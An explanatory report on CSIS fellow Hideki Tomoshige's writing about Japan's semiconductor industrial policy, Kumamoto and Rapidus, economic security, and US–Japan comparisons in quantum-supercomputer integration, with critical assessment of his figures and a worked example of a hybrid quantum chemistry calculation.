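# Hideki Tomoshige on US–Japan cooperation in artificial intelligence and emerging technology

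## Who Hideki Tomoshige is and what the published work covers

Hideki Tomoshige is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, and writes about semiconductors (the chips inside computers), quantum technology and public funding for both. Japan and the United States each treat these technologies as a matter of national security, and each needs things the other makes. Tomoshige approaches their cooperation through hardware, examining who can build the machines that advanced computing runs on and how governments can help.

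Tomoshige studied law at Keio University in Japan and then took a master's degree in American foreign policy and international economics at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), according to Tomoshige's CSIS profile. Before the fellowship, Tomoshige researched economic security and cybersecurity policy for a member of the Diet, Japan's parliament. As a CSIS intern in 2022, Tomoshige wrote two articles on Japan's chip industry, *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* and *Japanese Semiconductor Industrial Policymaking in the Twenty-First Century*.

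Both the internship and the fellowship belong to CSIS's *Renewing American Innovation* program, which looks for policies and partnerships that will keep the United States a leading innovator and give all Americans a stake in the results. The program publishes reports, commentaries, a blog and a newsletter, and it holds events for officials, companies and universities. Its work therefore starts with an American question and treats Japan as a partner, a supplier or a comparison. Even the 2022 history of Japan's chip industry ends with its value to American policymakers.

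CSIS takes no policy positions of its own, and it prints a note under both 2022 articles attributing the views and conclusions solely to the author. Likewise, the opinions of CSIS colleagues on Japan or AI are not Tomoshige's.

### Economic security

Much of this writing is based on the idea of economic security, which means protecting a country from harm that comes through trade, supply chains, investment or the loss of key technology. For example, a government can stop exporting a mineral that another country's factories need, or one of its companies can buy the only firm that makes a vital part. Goto and Myers, in *Testing the Bond of Shared Economic Security Interests*, describe the idea as the merging of economics into national security, and say it gave Washington and Tokyo new ways to work together on economic questions that used to divide them.

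Akabane (2026) dates this worry in Japan to the oil crises of the 1970s, when the country saw how easily outsiders could disrupt its economy, though the debate then hardly went beyond fuel and raw materials. In May 2022 Japan enacted the Economic Security Promotion Act, which is much broader and covers supply chains and research on advanced technology.

In the 2022 survey, Tomoshige explained two terms from Japanese policy that recur in the discussion. Strategic autonomy means meeting Japan's security goals without depending too much on other countries. Strategic indispensability means being so strong in parts of a supply chain that other countries need Japan. An article from Keidanren (2022), the Japanese business federation, explains why a country would want both. Autonomy helps Japan withstand pressure, but it gives a hostile government no reason to hold back. If Japan alone makes something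 that government needs, Japan could retaliate by withholding it, and that prospect may be enough to deter the pressure. This argument seems right, but it assumes that Japan would cut off its exporters' customers and that those customers couldn't find a substitute in time.

Efforts to increase autonomy have achieved little. In *Economic security and new industrial policy*, Armstrong, Solís and Urata found that Japan had made little progress in reducing its dependence on China for critical products, and that export controls had ambiguous effects on trade.

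The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant*, written after Washington tightened controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, notes that the term is common in Japan but has no clear definition in the United States. Part of Tomoshige's work in 2022 was explaining Japanese policy vocabulary to American readers.

### Why chips and computing power matter to AI

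An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running text, images or code through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its predictions improve. Each later user request runs through the same numbers. Training the model and responding to requests both take an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done at the same time, so companies use large quantities of specialised chips in data centres. Better methods get more out of the same chips, but training a leading model still requires a lot of them.

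Such chips are hard to make. Tomoshige notes that smaller circuits run faster and cost less to power. This makes the newest manufacturing processes especially valuable, but very few companies have mastered them. Most chip designers own no factory and rely on a foundry, a company or plant that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundries in turn depend on machines and materials from a few suppliers, many of them Japanese. A failure at any point in the supply chain can delay every company further along, including those that build AI.

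*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security Regarding Its Section 232* (2025), a submission from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, put the chip industry at $627 billion in 2024 and the further economic activity it stimulates, including through AI, at $7 trillion a year. The second figure is much less certain because almost everything now contains a chip.

Kawase (2024), in *経済安全保障の時間枠組みとWTO安全保障例外*, a Japanese paper on the US–China chip dispute and trade law, notes that governments account for about 2 percent of final demand for chips, and armed forces for only part of that. Kawase still thinks a lead in chips is of great strategic importance because of what AI can do with them. AI can process more data than a human staff could and help commanders in the field make decisions, and a country with weaker AI would struggle to stop drones controlled by an enemy's AI. A government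 that cares about military AI therefore has reason to care about chip factories, even though nearly all their customers are civilian.

Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which follow the rules of quantum physics, while ordinary chips use switches that are either on or off. In principle, they could do certain calculations that no conventional computer can manage. Whether they will do much for AI is an open question, and it is where Tomoshige's writing comes closest to AI itself. *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*, a January 2026 CSIS report by Tomoshige and the CSIS adviser Phillip Singerman, has a short passage on "quantum AI". It describes how scientists in Anhui province used Origin Wukong, a Chinese quantum computer with 72 qubits, to fine-tune an AI model with over a billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and fine-tuning means training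 a finished model a little further on special data. Compared with low-rank adaptation, a common method on ordinary computers, the new method needed 76 percent less computing, cut learning errors by 15 percent, and improved accuracy by 8.4 percent on a set of psychological counselling data.

Tomoshige and Singerman call this a significant step but want outside checks and tests on larger and more varied data. There is reason to be more cautious than that, because a billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026. Low-rank adaptation is also already cheap, so saving on it does not reduce the main expense, which is training the original model.

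### What the publications cover

The two 2022 articles deal directly with Japan. One is a historical case study of the chip industry from the 1970s on, and a single history shows the order of events better than it shows their causes. The other surveys the plans and subsidies that Japanese politicians and ministries were putting in place, and was written before their results could be known.

Since 2025, most of Tomoshige's work has been on quantum technology. It is the subject of seven of the ten latest items on the CSIS profile, which run to October 2026, counting two podcast versions of written commentaries. None of the ten has Japan in its title. Tomoshige and Singerman discuss the government as a buyer of quantum technology, investment in national assets, and the use of SBIR, a federal program of research grants to small companies. A September 2026 commentary by Tomoshige alone covers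 the physical requirements for buildings that house quantum computers. These pieces all concern American policy, but a March 2026 commentary with Shruti Sharma, a CSIS colleague, compares the United States with Japan on joining quantum computers to conventional supercomputers.

The China report is part of a review of US opportunities in quantum technology that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department, requested from the CSIS program. It surveys China using public plans, funding announcements and claims about machines. Tomoshige and Singerman describe a Chinese state venture fund that will approach 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), with at least 70 percent of it for young companies. Many of the technical claims come from the Chinese developers themselves, and Tomoshige and Singerman acknowledge that no third party has verified the ones that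 put Chinese machines level with IBM's and Google's. The report also mistakenly cites Jiuzhang, a machine that computes with light, as proof of progress with trapped ions, which is a different technology. The most relevant finding for Japan is that Chinese research on combining quantum computers with supercomputers appears limited, since the American–Japanese comparison covers that same field.

Another group of reports looks at American regions. Tomoshige was one of six authors of a February 2026 study of Colorado's quantum industry, and he wrote a report on the Texas chip industry with Bailey Crane in October. His profile also lists a report on Chicago's quantum cluster, which CSIS credits to its scholars collectively. The program also holds events on regional industries. For CSIS's *Growing the Midwest Quantum Ecosystem* (2025), it held a full-day symposium with the University of Chicago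 on partnerships and investment in the region. These studies matter to Japan only indirectly, because a Japanese company or laboratory looking for an American partner will find one in a particular place.

An October 2025 event in Tokyo, which CSIS lists as "Accelerating Japan-U.S. Cooperation in Quantum Technologies", was closer to this report's subject. NY Creates, a chip research organisation in New York State whose president spoke there, says the event brought together government, industry and university leaders and included a panel on American quantum clusters. Neither account mentions a role for Tomoshige.

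CSIS also credits Tomoshige with writing on the legislative process behind reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), though none of the ten latest items is about it. CFIUS is a committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Congress overhauled it in 2018 through a law known as FIRRMA. Hanke (2021), in *David Hanke Testimony*, told a congressional commission that the drafting drew on hundreds of meetings and calls, that the bill had sponsors from both parties, and that large business associations supported the final version, partly because Congress paired it with a new export control law. The committee now has two competing jobs. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* explains that a presidential memorandum of February 2025 called for both faster foreign investment and tighter control of money from adversaries,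 above all China.

Japanese companies are among the investors that CFIUS examines, and Japan also screens foreign investment itself. Walters, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Japan has updated its review system in the hope of making it more like CFIUS. Countries that share sensitive technology have an interest in each other's screening, since the sale of a company in one can expose the other's secrets.

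Tomoshige has also written about India's chip industry. *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Shivakumar, Tomoshige and Bean, April 2026), a report, describes a country with established strength in chip design and many engineers that is now trying to add manufacturing and packaging (the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part). The obstacles are gaps in infrastructure, complicated regulation and a shortage of suitable workers. The authors see a chance for India to help spread out a supply chain that is still highly concentrated.

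Japan has a stake in that too. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *India's Semiconductor Moment* says that India has roughly 20 percent of the world's chip designers but lacks equipment, materials and packaging at scale. Japanese firms are strong in equipment and materials, so an Indian factory would be a likely customer for them as well as a second source of chips.

English searches and one Japanese search, which used a guessed spelling of the name, found no work by Tomoshige on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Earlier or Japanese-language work may exist, because the CSIS profile shows only the ten latest items. A gap would not be surprising, since other people at CSIS cover the subject. Its Wadhwani AI Center has published a series of reports on Japanese AI policy by Hiroki Habuka, a former official of Japan's economy ministry,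 according to the host of CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*. Another program, the CSIS Japan Chair, published *Norms in New Technological Domains*, in which Ichikawa (2025) discusses Japan's preference for guidelines over binding rules. The twelve CSIS experts who responded to the Trump administration's AI plan in July 2025 included Sujai Shivakumar, the director of Tomoshige's program, but not Tomoshige.

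## The case studies of Japan's semiconductor policy

Tomoshige's first 2022 article, a post on a CSIS blog, describes how Japanese companies grew to lead the world chip market in the 1970s and 1980s, how they lost that lead and declined in the 1990s and 2000s, and how the government has since tried to revive the industry. Tomoshige's main argument is that joint research, which the state promoted for decades, helped the industry grow but later made it harder for companies to change.

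### Joint research in the 1970s

In 1976 the Japanese government set up the Super LSI Technology Research Association with Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi Electric, NTT and Toshiba. LSI stands for large-scale integration, which means putting many circuits on one chip. Tomoshige puts the state's investment at $300 million. The six rivals ran a joint laboratory in Kanagawa prefecture that worked only on fundamental technology, so none had to share product secrets. Two other laboratories did more applied work in smaller groups, and makers of equipment and raw materials later joined in. By 1988 Japanese firms had 51 percent of world chip sales, which Tomoshige attributes partly to the common technical base the association gave them.

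*Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025), a paper for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, supports Tomoshige's market share figure, giving 48 percent for 1986 and over 50 percent around 1988. The subsidy figure is less certain. According to the paper, estimates vary but are typically about $150 million for 1976 to 1979, half of Tomoshige's figure. Tomoshige may have included the companies' contributions, but the article describes the whole sum as government money.

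How much the association mattered is also in dispute. Negrine and colleagues list other advantages Japanese chipmakers had in those years, such as cheap long-term loans from banks in their own business groups, large orders from NTT's growing telephone network, and great manufacturing skill. They add that companies didn't send their best people to the joint projects. The association may well have helped, but the firms were already strong.

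Two other claims in the history look wrong. Tomoshige writes that the association developed electron beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a beam of electrons, and that ASML, Nikon and Canon eventually commercialised it. Laboratories in Europe and the United States were already using the technique in the 1960s, so the association can at most have improved it. ASML, Nikon and Canon built their lithography businesses on machines that print chips with light. Chipmakers use electron beams mainly to make masks, the stencils for those machines, because drawing a pattern bit by bit is slow. Negrine and colleagues repeat the claim, but they cite only Tomoshige for it, so their paper doesn't confirm it.

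The other doubtful claim is about research spending. Citing a report from Ritsumeikan Business School, Tomoshige writes that work on chipmaking equipment took 26 percent of Japan's total research and development spending in 1977, up from 2 percent at the start of the decade. This is very unlikely to be true of the whole country, which was also paying for research on cars, steel, chemicals and medicine. A share of research spending within the chip industry would be much easier to believe, and that qualification may have been omitted by mistake. The main argument doesn't depend on either claim, but this article alone is not sufficient evidence for them.

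### The 1986 agreement

By the 1980s American officials suspected Japanese firms of "dumping", which means selling abroad at very low prices to drive out competitors, while keeping foreign chips out of Japan. Tomoshige explains that Japan feared losing access to the American market and so made concessions in the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986. The agreement let Washington set minimum prices for chips in the United States and raised the foreign share of Japan's market from 10 to 20 percent. In Tomoshige's account these terms hurt Japanese companies abroad and at home, and allowed firms from the United States, South Korea and elsewhere to take most of the world market.

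In *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, Akabane (2026) writes that the 1986 agreement called for a larger foreign share, but that 20 percent became an explicit target only in the revised agreement of 1991. The price rules didn't bind Korean companies, so they could undercut Japanese ones. Negrine and colleagues add that the minimum prices also applied in other countries, and that the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs in 1987 when it decided that Japan wasn't complying.

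Tomoshige's dates don't fit easily with the claim that the agreement caused the decline, since Japan's 51 percent share came two years after it. A delayed effect is plausible, because a minimum price raises revenue on every chip sold while attracting competitors, who need years to build factories. South Korea didn't pass Japan in memory chips until 1998. But by then Japanese chipmakers had faced many other problems. The yen had risen sharply after 1985, which made Japanese exports more expensive, and Japan's asset bubble had burst, which made it hard to borrow for new plants. Buyers had also moved from mainframes to personal computers, where a low price mattered more than the long-term reliability that Japanese memory chips offered. The agreement probably did some of the damage, but we can't determine how much from this history.

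### Why the later joint projects failed

In the 1990s the semiconductor industry was splitting into companies that designed chips and companies that manufactured them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), now the dominant maker of advanced chips, had started in 1987 as the first company that only manufactured chips for others. Japanese companies still did both, and their government wanted them to specialise.

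In 2001 the Japanese government set aside more than $300 million for the Hinomaru Foundry, a shared factory involving 11 companies and meant to let them concentrate on design. Other programmes, ASKA and MIRAI, worked on the 65- and 45-nanometre generations of chips (smaller numbers mark newer generations). In December 2005 the government called on Hitachi, Toshiba and Renesas to build joint 65-nanometre factories. The three companies decided the plan couldn't work commercially and dropped it in 2006.

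Tomoshige gives two reasons why Japanese firms failed to adapt. The first is that flat sales of digital products in Japan left the companies with less to invest, and they were unwilling to give up any division that still brought in revenue, even if specialising would have been more profitable. The second is that years of joint work had standardised the companies' technology and levelled out the differences between them. This does little harm while they are all trying to catch up with the same American leaders, but when the business itself changes, an industry of similar companies is less likely to contain one that already does things the new way.

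The article has little evidence for this attractive argument. It doesn't measure how alike the firms were, or compare companies that joined the projects with companies that stayed out. Negrine and colleagues accept the argument, but largely by citing Tomoshige, and some of their other material points to different causes. Japan's trade ministry required any foreign firm that licensed technology to one Japanese company to license it to every other that asked, which would have made the companies alike even without joint laboratories. Most chipmakers were also divisions of big electronics groups with similarly broad product ranges. Foreign designers hesitated to use Japanese factories because they feared that the manufacturers would copy their chips, while TSMC's charter barred it from selling chips of its own. Designers would have had the same fear if the Japanese industry had been more varied.

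The American experience also counts against the simple argument that joint research always leaves an industry unable to change. Washington set up a research consortium called Sematech in response to Japan's success, and Negrine and colleagues say it played a pivotal role in reviving the American industry. They credit Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, who left the company to run Sematech and got the member firms to contribute money and their best engineers. Much seems to depend on how seriously the members take joint research.

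A history of one country lacks that kind of comparison. Tomoshige's article shows that joint projects don't always work, but it can't separate the effects of the trade agreement, the yen, the personal computer and the foundry model, because they all arrived within about a decade. It is also weak evidence about cooperation between allies, because a trade dispute is the only interaction between the two governments that it describes at any length.

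The dispute still matters to the people who now have to cooperate. *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry*, a 2023 CSIS report by Tomoshige's colleagues Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, quotes Orii Yasumitsu, a senior executive at the new Japanese chipmaker Rapidus. Orii complained that American regulations had once weakened Japan's chip industry and that Washington was again using regulation to try to regain supremacy.

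### Strategic autonomy and indispensability in 2022

Tomoshige's second 2022 article for CSIS describes Japan's efforts to rebuild its chip industry. Much of the push came from politicians. In May 2021 more than 100 members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, including the former prime ministers Shinzo Abe and Taro Aso, formed a parliamentary group on chips. Its chairman, Akira Amari, called for more than $100 billion of public and private investment over ten years. The economy ministry prepared a strategy to secure the budget.

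The party's recommendations rested on strategic autonomy (not depending too much on other countries) and strategic indispensability (being needed by them), and Tomoshige sorts the government's measures under these two goals. These are the main sums in Tomoshige's survey:

| Goal | Purpose of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A chip plant in Kumamoto, built by TSMC, Sony and the car-parts maker Denso | up to $4.76 billion |
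| Autonomy | A plant in Mie prefecture belonging to Kioxia, a memory-chip maker | up to $929 million |
| Indispensability | Research on 2-nanometre manufacturing and advanced packaging, 2021–2025 | about $420 million |
| Indispensability | Research on power chips, which handle high voltages and large currents | about $500 million |

Japan also sought autonomy in raw materials. China supplied 60 percent of its rare earth imports, so Japan changed its mining law to allow more surveying and development of deposits in its waters, near the island of Minamitori. To pursue indispensability, the government subsidised 134 companies in the chip sector to keep the rest of the world reliant on Japanese materials and equipment.

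Tomoshige's dollar figures for the Kumamoto and Kioxia subsidies are more than a third too high. They match a rate of exactly 100 yen to the dollar, at a time when a dollar bought considerably more yen. Tomoshige's colleagues give the Kumamoto subsidy as 476 billion yen, or $3.5 billion, and the Kioxia subsidy as 92.9 billion yen, or $680 million. The dollar figures for the research budgets are probably too high for the same reason.

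Japan has had more success with indispensability than with its other goal, and some of that success came from a project that missed its main target. The government paid for a large clean room in Tsukuba for research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the light-based printing method used to make today's most advanced chips. Canon and Nikon gave up on building the machines, and ASML of the Netherlands is now the only supplier. But Negrine and colleagues report that the work greatly helped Japanese makers of masks, silicon wafers and photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a wafer), and these companies remain essential to EUV production worldwide. The history of joint projects in Tomoshige's first article is mostly about chipmakers, so it leaves out this kind of success.

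### The advice to the allies

Tomoshige recommends that the United States and Japan seek to understand each other's systems and policies better so that they can work together on supply chains. Studying Japan's new chip policy could help officials find effective ways to cooperate. This knowledge was immediately relevant to the Basic Principles on Semiconductor Cooperation, which the two countries adopted on 4 May 2022. The principles set out a shared vision for a more resilient chip supply chain. Later that month, President Biden and Prime Minister Kishida agreed on a joint task force to explore developing next-generation chips on the basis of those principles.

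Some evidence supports the advice. Japan soon announced a research body, the Leading-Edge Semiconductor Technology Center, modelled on an American one. The idea reportedly came out of the talks that produced the Basic Principles. This is the kind of learning from another country's system that Tomoshige had in mind. But Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell note in their CSIS report that the two countries had announced similar agreements for decades, often with little practical effect. They expected more this time because of China's assertiveness and the pandemic chip shortages. If they were right, a shared sense of danger did more for cooperation than better knowledge of each other's ministries.

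Rapidus, the most important joint project, also began before the agreement. According to Akabane, it goes back to the summer of 2020, when IBM telephoned Tetsuro Higashi, a former chairman of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and proposed making 2-nanometre chips in Japan. Higashi and a colleague then took the idea to the economy ministry. A company therefore started the project, although official agreements may have made it easier to fund and defend.

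### Kumamoto in late 2026

The Kumamoto plant, which received the largest subsidy in Tomoshige's survey, went well at first. Construction began in April 2022, the plant opened in February 2024, and production started late that year. Negrine and colleagues contrast this with the delays at TSMC's factories in Arizona. They also note that the Arizona factories make more advanced chips, have customers such as Apple and Nvidia, and quickly became profitable, while weak demand and competition in older types of chips slowed Kumamoto's expansion.

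Akabane judges each project by what it does for its suppliers and customers. Kumamoto does well by that test because it gives Japanese equipment and materials makers another customer, and its 12- to 28-nanometre chips go into Japanese cars, industrial machines and household electronics. Akabane also reports critics' objections that TSMC owns more than 80 percent of the venture, and that mask-making and final packaging stay in Taiwan, so a crisis there could still stop the supply.

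The plans have since changed. In October 2026 the economy ministry approved a switch to 3-nanometre chips at a second Kumamoto plant, which would be the first in Japan to make them, as Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reported. TSMC judged that AI demand was growing and that it should make more powerful chips. The new plan is for 6,000 wafers a month from December 2028, instead of 48,000 mostly at 6 to 12 nanometres. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once.) The first plant will stop making 12- to 16-nanometre chips and will produce 45,000 wafers a month instead of 55,000.

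Together, the two plants would make about half as many wafers as Japan had expected. The ministry says it accepted the cut in return for higher performance, and each 3-nanometre wafer is worth far more than an older one. This is only a first phase, and TSMC intends to add capacity if Japan provides more money. Still, the change weakens Akabane's favourable verdict, which depended on chips that Japanese manufacturers use now. According to the 2023 CSIS report, Denso had regarded 10-nanometre chips from the second plant as essential for self-driving cars. Under the approved plans, Kumamoto will make 3-nanometre chips and 22- to 28-nanometre chips, but not the 10-nanometre chips Denso wanted.

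The gains for the region are mixed too. Wang (2026), in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*, found that chip output has jumped 60 percent in Kyushu, the island where Kumamoto lies, but local companies have captured only a limited share of the spending. An often-quoted forecast of $51 billion in economic benefits over ten years comes from a local financial group, and Negrine and colleagues warn that such studies rely on data and assumptions from parties with a stake in the project. TSMC is at least doing more packaging and chip design work in Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*, and this could in time answer part of the complaint about Taiwan.

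### Rapidus in late 2026

Tomoshige's survey describes the government's 2-nanometre research and its search for partners such as IBM, but doesn't mention Rapidus, which launched in August 2022. The state has now put 2.6 trillion yen into the company, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is about $15 billion, more than thirty times the research budget in Tomoshige's list. Chiang reported in *Japan injects JPY150B into Rapidus to push for 2nm production by 2027* (2026) that the latest 150 billion yen, in June 2026, will pay for buildings, equipment and research on 2- and 1.4-nanometre chips.

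Japanese companies' own factories had been stuck at about 40 nanometres, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations. It licenses IBM's technology and has sent more than 100 engineers to learn it at a research centre in Albany, New York. The technical work has gone better than sceptics feared. James (2026) reports in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that by July 2026 the company had a working prototype of a 2-nanometre transistor and was running EUV equipment at its Hokkaido site, but had no committed high-volume customers. It plans to start commercial production between October 2027 and March 2028.

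In October 2026 Rapidus announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips for its factory. Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, quote an investor who sees this as progress but not yet as a sign of sales. An executive at one potential customer told them their company couldn't simply move its orders to Rapidus, because TSMC might not take it back if Rapidus failed. The case for Rapidus is that TSMC can't serve everyone. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said many smaller buyers can't get capacity at TSMC because they are a low priority.

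This difficulty ended the shared factory in 2006, when the companies decided it had no commercial future. Negrine and colleagues think Japan has learned from its earlier failures, because it now works with foreign firms and backs two quite different projects instead of a single national one. They still rate Rapidus as high risk. They found no independent study of its costs and benefits, and note that the government asked for voting rights in return for more money when it could have demanded more private investment. Mass production may require about 5 trillion yen in all, and private backers had contributed little by mid-2025.

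Akabane also doubts that Rapidus would serve Japan's economic security even if it succeeds. Few Japanese companies use 2-nanometre chips, so most of the output would go to American makers of phones and data-centre equipment. Akabane classes the project as one for autonomy, and by that standard the objection is strong, at least until Japanese carmakers need such chips for self-driving vehicles.

Tomoshige, however, listed 2-nanometre research under indispensability, where the aim is for other countries to depend on Japan. American customers would then be a reason to build the factory, but they would also have to need it, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all compete for the same business. Rapidus could be a useful extra supplier for the United States and still give Japan much less leverage than its photoresist makers already do.

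## The comparison of American and Japanese quantum computing

In March 2026, Tomoshige and Shruti Sharma argued in a CSIS commentary, *Pioneering Quantum-Supercomputing Integration*, that the United States leads in both supercomputers and quantum computers but lags behind Europe and Japan in integrating them. They want the federal government to close the gap by funding shared test facilities, open-source software and training.

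A supercomputer combines a very large number of conventional processors. The fastest American ones, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, do more than a billion billion calculations a second. Tomoshige and Sharma think further gains will be difficult because circuits are getting harder to shrink, smaller transistors no longer use less power, and the machines already need an unsustainable amount of electricity. They see the quantum computer as an accelerator that takes over the parts of a calculation a conventional machine can't do.

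### How a hybrid calculation works

The commentary describes this division of labour only in general terms, so an example from chemistry may help. Suppose a chemist wants to know how much energy it takes to pull apart the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule. That depends on how the electrons spread themselves over the places open to them, called orbitals. A common simplified description has ten electrons, five of each spin, in 26 orbitals. Five electrons can occupy 26 orbitals in 65,780 ways, so the two groups together have 65,780 × 65,780, or about 4.3 billion, possible arrangements. The molecule's real state is a mixture of them, but most contribute almost nothing. One hybrid method, sample-based quantum diagonalisation, uses a quantum computer to find the arrangements that matter:

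1. A conventional computer makes a rough calculation of the molecule and turns it into instructions for 52 qubits, one for each combination of orbital and spin. A qubit that reads 1 stands for an electron in that place, and 0 for an empty place.
2. The quantum computer puts its qubits into a state that resembles the molecule's and measures them. This gives one string of ones and zeros, which is one arrangement of the electrons. It does this many thousands of times, and the arrangements with the most weight in the state tend to come up most often.
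3. Today's qubits make many errors. A string with eleven ones must be wrong, since there are only ten electrons, so a conventional computer repairs it by changing the digit most likely to be at fault.
4. The supercomputer builds a matrix H, a square table with one row and one column for each arrangement in the sample. The entries come from the known physics of electrons and nuclei. It then solves Hc = Ec for the lowest possible value of E, which is the estimated energy of the molecule. The list of numbers c gives the share of each arrangement in the mixture.
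5. The solution shows which orbitals are usually full. The computer uses this to repair the faulty strings better, and repeats the work until the energy stops falling.

With 100,000 arrangements in the sample, the matrix has 100,000 rows instead of 4.3 billion. The chemist repeats the calculation with the atoms far apart, and the difference between the two energies is the strength of the bond. An incomplete sample can make the estimated energy too high but never too low, so when two samples give different energies, the lower one is closer to the true value.

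Conventional programs can also pick out important arrangements, so a quantum computer is only worth using if it finds better ones for the same effort. Because a supercomputer can solve this nitrogen problem in full, the problem is a good test of the method but doesn't prove a quantum advantage. Researchers in Japan are trying to go further. *Team Principal Yunoki and others join QII Workshop* (2025), from the national research institute RIKEN, reports that one of the institute's team leaders gave a keynote at the University of Tokyo on hybrid calculations of electrons in molecules.

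In the nitrogen example, the quantum and conventional computers only exchange files, so they could be in different cities. They need to be side by side for other uses, such as correcting the quantum computer's errors while it runs, which requires sending measurements to a conventional processor and getting instructions back almost at once. Tomoshige and Sharma count this fast feedback among the main benefits of putting both machines in one building.

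### The Japanese systems and the evidence for a lag

Tomoshige and Sharma name six quantum computers that Japan has connected or plans to connect to supercomputers. Fugaku is RIKEN's supercomputer in Kobe, and ABCI-Q belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology.

| Supercomputer | Supplier of the quantum computer | How its qubits work | Supplier's home |
|---|---|---|---|
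| Fugaku | Fujitsu with RIKEN | superconducting circuits | Japan |
| Fugaku and machines at two universities | Quantinuum | trapped ions | United States |
| Fugaku and machines at two universities | IBM | superconducting circuits | United States |
| ABCI-Q | QuEra | neutral atoms | United States |
| ABCI-Q | OptQC | light | Japan |
| ABCI-Q | Fujitsu | superconducting circuits | Japan |

The Quantinuum and IBM machines are part of a national platform that also includes supercomputers at the University of Tokyo and Osaka University. Europe has a larger programme, in which eight supercomputer centres in eight countries are each getting a quantum computer. Six of the countries had signed contracts when Tomoshige and Sharma wrote.

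They list much less on the American side. Oak Ridge has $125 million for this work through 2030, and in 2025 it announced two small quantum computers, one already installed and one scheduled. Nine Department of Energy laboratories are adopting NVQLink, Nvidia's fast connection between quantum and conventional processors. Massachusetts has a $16 million project to install a QuEra machine at a computing centre, with $11 million from the company. The National Quantum Initiative Act, the 2018 law behind most federal quantum research, provides no explicit budget for large hybrid systems.

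This suggests that Japan has the better organised programme, but it is weaker evidence that Japan leads in working systems. By the commentary's account, Japan had completed only one of the six pairings, the one from 2023, and was still building the national platform. Although the commentary came out in March 2026, it describes the arrival of ABCI-Q's three quantum computers "in 2025" as a future event.

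In a companion piece, *Government as a Demand Creator for the Quantum Industry*, Tomoshige and Phillip Singerman specify that the United States is behind in the number of completed or scheduled systems and in the variety of quantum technologies they use. Including scheduled systems raises a country's total before those systems are finished. Neither commentary compares what the systems have calculated, how often they work, or how many researchers use them.

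The count also leaves out remote access. Tomoshige and Singerman note in *Investing in National Assets for Quantum Commercialization* that Oak Ridge already runs a programme that gives researchers time on quantum computers. A chemist could use it to do the nitrogen calculation without having a quantum computer on site. The United States may therefore be further behind in installing these machines than in learning to use them.

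### The systems running in late 2026

Japan has kept upgrading its machines. RIKEN announced on 10 November that its Quantinuum computer, Reimei, now has 56 qubits, any of which can interact directly with any other, according to EconoTimes' *RIKEN and Quantinuum Upgrade Reimei to a 56-Qubit System*. That is just enough for the 52-qubit nitrogen calculation. Reimei is in Wako, near Tokyo, more than 400 kilometres from Fugaku in Kobe. At that distance, the two can work on a chemistry problem together, but Fugaku can't correct Reimei's errors as they happen.

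In August 2026 the Institute for Molecular Science unveiled Shunkai, a neutral-atom quantum computer, adding another type of machine to those Japan builds for itself (*IMS Unveils Japan's First Full-stack Neutral-atom Quantum Computer "Shunkai," Now Operational*, 2026). This strengthens Japan in quantum hardware, where Tomoshige and Sharma put the United States ahead, but a quantum computer on its own isn't a hybrid system.

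The American position is less clear. The trade magazine *Intelligent CIO North America* describes IBM's plans to work with the Quantum Science Center at Oak Ridge on new algorithms and on running quantum computers smoothly with supercomputers. In *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure* (September 2026), Tomoshige mentions a pilot deployment called Quantum Genesis as a possible source of data on maintenance, cooling water and helium losses. Neither gives the number of American hybrid systems in operation. Japan probably still has the more coordinated national effort, but the evidence doesn't establish how large its lead was by the end of 2026 or whether it has produced better science.

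Japan also has weaknesses that don't show up in a count of machines. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan needs to take the quantum-technology leap* argues that the country trails other advanced economies in commercialisation and private investment, despite 1.05 trillion yen (about $7.4 billion) of public money for quantum computing and next-generation chips. This is plausible, but the article exaggerates American investment. It says Nvidia and Apple will invest $500 billion in "quantum-related fields" over four years. Tomoshige and Singerman put all private investment in quantum technology in 2024 at $2.6 billion, so very little of that $500 billion can be for quantum computers.

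### Competitor, model or partner

Tomoshige and Sharma treat Japan mainly as a rival. They write that the United States faces gaps in deployment compared with "international competitors such as Europe and Japan". They also treat Japan as something of a model, contrasting limited American efforts with the "coordinated national efforts" in Japan and Europe. They propose no joint project with Japan and want the new facilities to serve researchers in the United States.

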